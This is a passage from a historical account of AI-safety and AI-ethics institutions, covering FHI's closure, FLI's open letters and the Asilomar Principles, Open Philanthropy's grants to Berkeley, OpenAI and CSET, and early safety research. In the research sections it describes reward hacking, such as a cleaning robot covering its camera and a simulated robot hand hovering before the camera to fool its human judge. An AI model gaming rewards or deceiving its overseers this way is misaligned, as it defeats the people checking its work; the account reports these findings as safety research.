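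The malicious-use report also discussed when researchers should withhold results, a question that other FHI staff had studied in general terms. If ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous finding, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication was safe, the chance that at least one would publish is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, even though all ten mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse and suggested that groups in such a position should defer to one another's judgement. However, a mistaken majority could then suppress something useful.

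The governance programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

### The Cambridge centres

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn, who had also donated to MIRI, supplied early funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became CSER's first executive director, and Sandberg credits him with making the centre a reality. CSER studied biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. Sandberg describes CSER and FHI as siblings that took different approaches to the same subject.

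The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with Price as academic director and the philosopher Stephen Cave as executive director. Its partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research across disciplines, gave it £10 million over ten years. This was a longer commitment than FHI usually received, and the trust had no particular attachment to effective altruism or to the technology companies.

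The Leverhulme centre was meant to study present and future AI together. Its projects included work on trust in existing systems, the alignment of advanced ones, and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the split between the near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. Techniques for explaining a system's decisions, for example, can help a person who has been refused a loan today and may later help engineers check a far more capable system. Decisions about today's systems can also establish laws and habits that govern later ones.

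Prunkl, at FHI, and Whittlestone, at the Leverhulme centre, together criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term", a good example of what the links between Oxford and Cambridge could produce. But researchers who share techniques can still have different priorities. One who thinks extinction is a serious possibility and one who thinks it a distraction can agree that explanations are valuable and still spend a budget differently. The later figures on co-authorship suggest that the Leverhulme centre's approach did not become the norm.

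### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising funds and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the institute closed.

Sandberg attributes the decline to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. He also blames the institute for putting too little effort into its relations with the faculty, misjudging how its messages would sound to outsiders, and keeping an informal structure after outgrowing it.

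Oxford gave little explanation. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The spokesperson acknowledged FHI's "important contribution" to an emerging field, but did not mention the freeze or accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

Independent reporting supports parts of each side's case. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found that every former staff member he spoke to believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work. He also found complaints about FHI's conduct, including that staff had travelled without risk assessments and had left the faculty paying for a SIM card they had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In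 his resignation letter of August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

This account gives less of the faculty's side because the faculty's chair declined to comment and Oxford sent Ough only its public statement. His article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. The freeze was also not total. Ough reports that the university sometimes relaxed it after negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists a $3.1 million grant, labelled 2021, made through the university for early-career researchers at the institute.

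Some outsiders suspected that FHI closed because of an email Bostrom wrote in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email and apologised for it in January 2023. Oxford suspended him and investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter turned critic, saw the email as evidence of a problem with the institute's whole outlook, which Torres called "eugenics on steroids", as reported in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Bostrom says Oxford told him that the email played no part in the closure and that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze began more than two years before the email became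 public, so the email cannot have started the trouble, though it is unlikely to have helped.

The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and also studied large questions about the future, was still open when FHI closed. Ough describes it as "more academically legible". The faculty evidently tolerated the subject, but found it hard to accommodate a fast-growing group of mostly non-philosophers who cared little for the papers and procedures by which the faculty judged its own work.

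## The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American charity that campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology, above all AI. Five people founded it in March 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark; the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, who became a research scientist at DeepMind; and Jaan Tallinn, already a donor to MIRI and the Cambridge centre. FLI did little research of its own. It brought researchers together, collected their signatures and distributed money from donors. Unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, it had no faculty to answer to, and in 2015 it still ran entirely on volunteers.

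### A meeting, a letter and $10 million

From 2 to 5 January 2015 FLI held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Academics who would have hesitated to visit MIRI could attend it without embarrassment. The organisers kept the press out and forbade participants to repeat anyone's remarks without permission. The scientific committee, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell. One session, with Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk as speakers and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the panel, asked whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was science or fiction. Other sessions dealt with jobs, the prospects for human-level AI, and who should be liable when a driverless car kills someone.

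A week later FLI published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 scientists among the first signers. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total later passed 8,000. The letter contained no predictions about superintelligence and proposed no restrictions. Someone who thought such machines were centuries away could sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many researchers feared them.

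A longer document described the research that the letter called for. It divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that engineers have built a system to its specification, and validity concerns whether the specification was what they wanted. Bostrom's paperclip machine would meet its specification, but the specification would be wrong. Security concerns tampering by outsiders. Control concerns people's ability to correct a running system, and it includes the shutdown problem. The document also proposed work on employment, legal liability and autonomous weapons. It gave computer scientists a list of respectable problems about a year and a half before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did so in more detail.

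On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million for research. He gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He probably needed little persuading, since he had signed the letter and was already an adviser to CSER in Cambridge. But by pointing to the letter, he could present the gift as support for mainstream scientists. According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

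### The first grant round

FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of Musk's money, and nearly 300 teams applied. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to the total after its staff read the applications and decided that $6 million would leave good ones unfunded.

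The extra money from Open Philanthropy also solved a timing problem. Musk's gift allowed FLI to spend exactly $2 million a year for three years, but some applicants wanted funding for only one or two. If the reviewers had committed the first year's $2 million and $300,000 of it had gone to one-year projects, the remaining projects would have needed only $1.7 million in the second year, leaving $300,000 unused. Open Philanthropy did not impose this restriction, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

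The largest award went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put it at $1.5 million. The other 36 averaged about $150,000. Three projects tried to make AI systems learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to study the alignment of superintelligent systems, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University won one for systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, wanted systems to notice when they faced a situation their designers had not foreseen. Other winners studied the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons.

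Russell, Dietterich and at least four other winners had been in San Juan six months earlier, though some overlap was unavoidable in so small a field. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the final selection meeting and thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favouring either established academics or existing safety researchers. They were less happy with the preparations. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have helped drive away some strong teams from leading universities. Deep learning ended up under-represented among the winning projects, although it was already at the centre of AI research. FLI's estimate of the number of high-quality proposals had also led Open Philanthropy to expect more very strong ones than it found.

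Open Philanthropy called FLI's grant round the first set of grants expressly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It thought some of the recipients would have found money elsewhere, and valued the grants partly for encouraging talented people to stay interested in the field. FLI reserved the other $4 million of Musk's gift for the areas that turned out to be most promising.

### The letter against autonomous weapons

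On 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh released a letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Such weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and the signers expected them to be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare materials, so an arms race could make them cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. The letter acknowledged that machines might spare the lives of the soldiers they replaced, but argued that fewer casualties would make it easier for governments to go to war.

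FLI's part in the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons was mostly practical. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" the letter, which by then had over 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from others. FLI put the text on its website and checked the names. The signature count in FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) later reached 34,378.

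The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had been seeking a ban since early 2013, and its members spent years lobbying diplomats for a treaty. Late in 2013, well before FLI took up the subject, governments agreed to discuss the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which they had already banned blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter as outside support. FLI could add the names of people who built AI, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and more than a dozen current and past presidents of professional associations.

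In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield credits such researchers with helping to make autonomous weapons an international issue, but acknowledges that they had not won a ban. Belfield worked at CSER, which had supported the San Juan meeting, and his account is sympathetic. It also describes a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, which fifty researchers announced in April 2018 because they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to work on them. It stood to lose collaborators, whereas the thousands who signed the 2015 letter had no comparable hold over governments. In September 2026 ministers at a forum that FLI co-sponsored were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty.

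### Writing the Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 FLI held a two-day workshop for its grant recipients at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast, followed by a larger meeting of two and a half days. Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for splicing DNA from different organisms. According to Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), the 2017 guests were all invited, and were AI researchers from universities and companies, together with economists, lawyers and philosophers. They also included a United Nations weapons inspector and the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, according to Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended. He reported in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that most guests were American or European, and that when they discussed how to prevent an arms race, they realised they lacked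 similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

The organisers wanted to find out whether the guests shared a vision for AI. They began with published reports on how to manage the technology, listed the proposals, and merged those that overlapped. Before the meeting they sent the long list to the guests and revised it heavily in response to their feedback. At Asilomar, small groups debated each principle and sometimes produced several rival wordings. A final survey measured support for every version, and the organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

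Under that rule, eleven people in a room of a hundred could block a principle. A precise principle that 85 people liked would fail, so the rule favoured vaguer ones that nobody minded. Alexander called most of the drafts "generic platitudes", and described a lunch at which some guests rolled their eyes and others nearly came to blows over the wording. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also attended, thought the job was unusually hard because the field had "no cohesive identity", a remark quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

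The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. One of the thirteen requires any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". A risk score like COMPAS, whose vendor kept the calculations private, would have trouble meeting that standard. A court could explain a score well and still make more errors against black defendants, but none of the 23 principles mentions discrimination. The last principle would permit developing superintelligence only if it served widely accepted moral aims and was "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

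Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio all signed. At one count, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people had signed. As with the first open letter, a signature could mean several things. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but it bothered him because he thought it distracted people from job losses and terrorism and implied that superhuman machines were close. FLI published his objection alongside the principles.

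Alexander thought the meeting had also made safety research respectable. One speaker described a young researcher who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. At Asilomar, such researchers could watch famous colleagues applaud a call to break the taboo. Alexander added drily that the conference made everyone believe there was a consensus, whether or not one existed.

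### California's endorsement and the critics

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution endorsing the principles. LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) records that the Assembly adopted it in June and the state Senate approved it by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and places no duties on anyone, which probably helps to explain why nobody voted against it. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but conceded that the principles did not set up enforceable policies.

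Many critics have objected to the way FLI produced the text. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that an invited group of wealthy people and technology companies with a financial interest in AI set the terms for everyone else's discussion of it. The paper compares the meeting with the one in 1975. The biologists had discussed laboratory hazards they understood, and had first paused the research, but critics still accused them of settling a public matter among themselves. Paul Berg, who led the 1975 effort, later warned that once corporate researchers dominated a field, it would be too late for scientists to work with the public on regulation.

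Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan also name people who were missing in 2017, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker, who became leading critics of AI's present harms. They find much of the wording empty. One principle calls for "healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers without saying what would make it healthy. Another gives people rights over data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. Their charge that the principles concentrate on distant dangers is less convincing, since only five of the 23 are under the longer-term heading. The list doesn't mention discrimination, which supports their point about the guests, because Buolamwini or Gebru would very likely have raised it.

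The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* argues that such conferences improve common understanding by bringing together experts from industry, universities and different countries. FLI also presented the principles as the start of a discussion, invited the public to join in, and published interviews with signers who had doubts. This is a reasonable defence of holding a private meeting, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who chose the guests, and the public could comment on the principles only after the guests had settled the wording.

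### Wealth and a wider public

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave FLI a gift of cryptocurrency that left it with an endowment of $665.8 million, about 95 times what it had awarded in its first grant round. FLI no longer needed donors such as Musk or Open Philanthropy to pay for its programmes.

In March 2023 FLI published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited the Asilomar Principles and collected more than 31,000 signatures. No leading developer paused in response. Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

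FLI then looked for support far beyond AI research. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. A declaration FLI organised in March 2026 had over a million signatures by September. The backers included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and a large teachers' union.

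In 2017 FLI asked the heads of AI companies to sign principles for developing superintelligence responsibly. The 2026 declaration called for criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. By then FLI had more than 35 full-time staff and described itself as the world's oldest AI think tank, although MIRI is fourteen years older.

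## Open Philanthropy and the safety groups at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's first grant round, an early experiment in a field where it soon became the dominant funder. Between 2016 and 2019 it helped launch a research centre at Berkeley, took a seat on the board of the AI laboratory OpenAI, and paid for a new policy think tank in Washington. In the same years, researchers at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind turned worries about uncontrollable machines into problems engineers could test.

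### Choosing a cause

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It practised what it called "hits-based giving", accepting many failures in the hope of a few very large successes.

Open Philanthropy chose the fields it worked in by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. It defines importance by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. A neglected problem gets little attention from others, particularly other major philanthropists. A tractable one offers a funder clear ways to contribute to significant progress. A disease that kills millions may score low on neglectedness if governments already spend billions on it.

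Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend MIRI in 2012, was running Open Philanthropy by 2016 and making AI one of its main priorities. His case concerned "transformative AI", which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this within 20 years at 10 percent or more, with moderate confidence, and was much surer that it was at least 1 percent.

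Karnofsky then applied the three criteria in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On importance, he feared that terrorists or authoritarian rulers might misuse advanced AI, or that a very capable system might pursue a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough to make the risk important anyway. He ranked job losses lower because he expected them to come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders.

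He considered the field neglected because few groups worked on the gravest risks and their staff had little contact with mainstream machine learning. His main doubt had been whether the problem was tractable, since work done decades early might prove useless. He changed his mind partly because the technology might arrive sooner, and partly because researchers had described technical problems that seemed worth studying already. He also thought the work would train people who might be needed later, even if it produced no useful results.

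That last argument is hard to refute, because almost any project that attracts able people counts as progress. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who had studied MIRI's agenda, conceded in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, but said it at least gave the foundation something to measure.

Karnofsky also worried that he and his advisers were in an "echo chamber". His staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk with them, seeking out sceptics in particular, and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. They found fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers they suspected were sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably do more harm than good at that stage, but many people in AI ethics disagreed.

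### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, and Karnofsky added a link to it in his article within days. Its six authors included the four technical advisers who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year. They thought talk of superintelligence could make discussion vague, so they wrote about a robot that cleans an office. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the same problems using a robot in a home.

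Two of the problems come from giving the robot the wrong objective. If it earns points only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way, a negative side effect its designers forgot to forbid. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can throw a towel over its own camera, which researchers call reward hacking.

Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when people can check its work only occasionally. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but its owner won't want to answer a question about every object on the floor. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing a system from doing damage while it learns. A robot that experiments with mopping must not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. A robot trained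 in childless homes may be dangerous around a crawling baby.

The obvious remedies for side effects go wrong. A robot that loses points for any change to a room has reason to stop its owner from moving the chairs. The designers could penalise only changes that would not have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not a safe baseline for a robot carrying a heavy box. If they penalise the robot for being able to cause damage, it may smash a vase now so that it cannot break it later.

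DeepMind's safety team built small simulated worlds to test such remedies. Google, which had bought the London company in 2014, paid for the team, whose members included Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute. In one world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent earns points for reaching a goal, but a box blocks its way. The agent's reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up. The researchers keep a separate score, hidden from the agent, that deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, from which it can never be moved.

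Two leading learning methods of the time did poorly on the tests. The simulated worlds let engineers compare proposed solutions by score, which they could not do with thought experiments such as the paperclip maximiser. A method that succeeds in a small simulated world may still fail in a real setting such as a kitchen.

### Berkeley's uncertain machine

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* gives field-building as the main reason for the grant. A well-funded centre at a major university would let researchers learn about safety and make careers in it, and would establish the subject as a normal part of AI research. The foundation also knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority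 who was as focused on the risks.

Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, so Open Philanthropy's average of $1.1 million a year would cover much of the initial budget. He already had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from an American defence research agency, but had committed most of this money or soon would. Open Philanthropy gave even odds that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's advisers. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with nearly $12 million over another five years.

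The Berkeley group's central idea was that a machine should not start with a fixed objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both score points according to what the person wants, but only she knows what that is, and the robot must infer it from her behaviour. The robot should not adopt her desires as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her without wanting any itself.

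Older methods assumed that the person would act as well as she could, as if the robot were not there. That can be a bad way to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the person and the robot make paperclips and staples. She makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.52 points and a staple at 0.48, but the robot does not know at first which she prefers.

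If she thinks only of her own output, she makes two paperclips. The robot learns that she prefers paperclips but not that the preference is slight, so it makes 90 more, and the total value is 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 points on her own work. A robot that expects her to teach will infer that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each. The total is then 51 × 0.52 + 51 × 0.48 = 51.

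The first methods for solving such games worked poorly on realistic ones, because the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of preferences the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the calculation and the need to assume a perfectly rational person. MIRI's objection to the off-switch model, that designers must first describe the possibilities correctly, applies here too.

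### Training by comparison

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers applied a related idea to deep learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems for tasks where people can recognise good performance but cannot easily define or demonstrate it. For example, most people can tell whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a good backflip, but few could write a formula for one.

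The training works as a loop. The agent tries things out, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. She picks the better one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network, the kind of program on which deep learning relies, learns to give clips scores that predict her choices. The agent learns to behave in ways that earn high scores, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips. If two clips have total scores of A and B, the predicted chance that she prefers the first is

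e^A / (e^A + e^B).

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73 percent. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random one time in ten. They trained several such networks and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most.

Contractors with no knowledge of the method did most of the judging, after reading a sentence or two about each task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 judgements per task performed almost as well as agents trained on the true score. Seven Atari video games needed 5,500 judgements each, and the results varied. At Enduro, a driving game, the agent did better than one trained conventionally, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips may have confused the judges. For the backflip, the researchers made 900 judgements themselves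 in less than an hour.

Christiano and his co-authors ran each benchmark test with human judges only once, so luck may explain some of the differences between games. The low cost is more certain, with an Atari game requiring an estimated $36 of labour at the American minimum wage and $25 of computing.

They also found failures like those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In one test, a Pong agent trained only on computer-generated judgements collected at the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. OpenAI also reported that a simulated robot hand, trained to grasp a ball, learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to the person judging it to be holding the ball.

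*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) dealt with another weakness, which is that an agent exploring at random may never do anything interesting enough to judge. In the new version, the agent first imitated a human player and then improved through comparisons.

### A seat at OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. They said donors had pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation replied with a bigger proposal.

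Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a laboratory at the frontier would have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. It also thought safety researchers would need such laboratories to employ them and make their field respectable.

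The foundation disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both by then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Despite this candid disclosure, the decision was not independent. The foundation relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two most important laboratories of their kind.

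In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Benjamin Hoffman wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its real gain was the foundation's endorsement as a safety project. But the money probably did matter. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so the grant made up roughly a fifth of its donations.

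### The charter, the company and GPT-2

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building such systems first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified. OpenAI also argued in the charter that it had to stay at the cutting edge to have any influence, much as Open Philanthropy had argued when it made the grant.

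OpenAI needed more money than donors gave, so in March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. Few investments return that much, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI was extremely successful. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

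OpenAI had meanwhile tried a new way of publishing by releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that continues any piece of text by predicting the next word, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

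Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity and of stopping outsiders from checking its work. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model of similar size, which showed how little time one laboratory could gain by withholding a model. But the delay gave others a chance to study the smaller versions first, and OpenAI's decision became a test case for the questions about publication that FHI's researchers had raised.

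### Advice for Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made an even larger grant, of $55 million over five years, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Luke Muehlhauser, formerly MIRI's executive director, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy.

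Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the foundation expected governments to make important decisions about AI and wanted officials to have good advice. The foundation thought national-security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries, since a lead does not prevent accidents and pursuing one can start an arms race. It acknowledged that the centre might attract regulation too early, and that it might be too soon to give advice about such a poorly understood technology.

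The foundation also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, but the foundation awarded the centre a further $38.9 million that August. CSET later reported total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025 and a staff of over 50. These figures are good evidence that the centre had become established, but little evidence of whether officials grew more cautious.

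### The charge of feeding a race

Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful AI might neglect precautions. Critics say his foundation then helped to start such a race by supporting OpenAI with its money and reputation. OpenAI's safety work also proved commercially valuable. The company used a later form of training by human comparison to make ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 set off much of the competition between AI companies. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded another laboratory, Anthropic, with early investment from Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz.

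In the foundation's defence, OpenAI and DeepMind already existed in 2017, and DeepMind had Google's money. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI two years later was more than 30 times the size of the grant, which suggests that OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere, though perhaps later. If the laboratories were going to exist anyway, it was better to have people inside them who took the risks seriously. The critics reply that safety-minded people also made the laboratories more attractive to talented recruits who might otherwise have stayed away.

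Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion among effective altruists, one contributor warned that it is hard to establish what any director changed. OpenAI created its profit-making company while Karnofsky was a director, so if he wanted to prevent the commercial turn, he did not succeed. In November 2023 a later board, which included Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy and by then at CSET, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Staff and investors objected and he was back within days, so a board seat gave less control over the company than its formal powers implied.

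In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the change, which removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owns 26 percent of it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that most of the foundation's wealth is on paper, as shares. Don Howard, who runs a Californian foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first round of grants, worth $40.5 million, "an embarrassingly small amount".

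Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 as it took on more donors. It had by then directed over $4 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz, and in 2024 it directed more than $100 million from other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety, beginning in 2015, though MIRI had already been working for 15 years and Musk paid for most of the 2015 grant round. The foundation has a stronger claim to having given the field steady money and a place in universities and laboratories.

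## The AI Now Institute and the researchers of algorithmic fairness

The AI Now Institute is a policy research organisation in New York that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that build it. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group at Google, founded it at New York University (NYU) in 2017. They began with subjects such as jobs, inequality and civil rights, which Open Philanthropy had ranked lower or left to others.

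### From a symposium to an institute

On 7 July 2016 Crawford and Whittaker chaired a symposium on how AI would affect inequality, health, work and ethics over the next five to ten years. AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium* lists their partners as an NYU law centre and two White House bodies, one for science policy and one for economic policy. A hundred experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public event that evening. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016), Crawford asked who would benefit from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and "who is going to face the risks". ProPublica had published its COMPAS investigation six weeks earlier, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come out in June, so AI ethics and AI safety got much of their agendas in the same few weeks.

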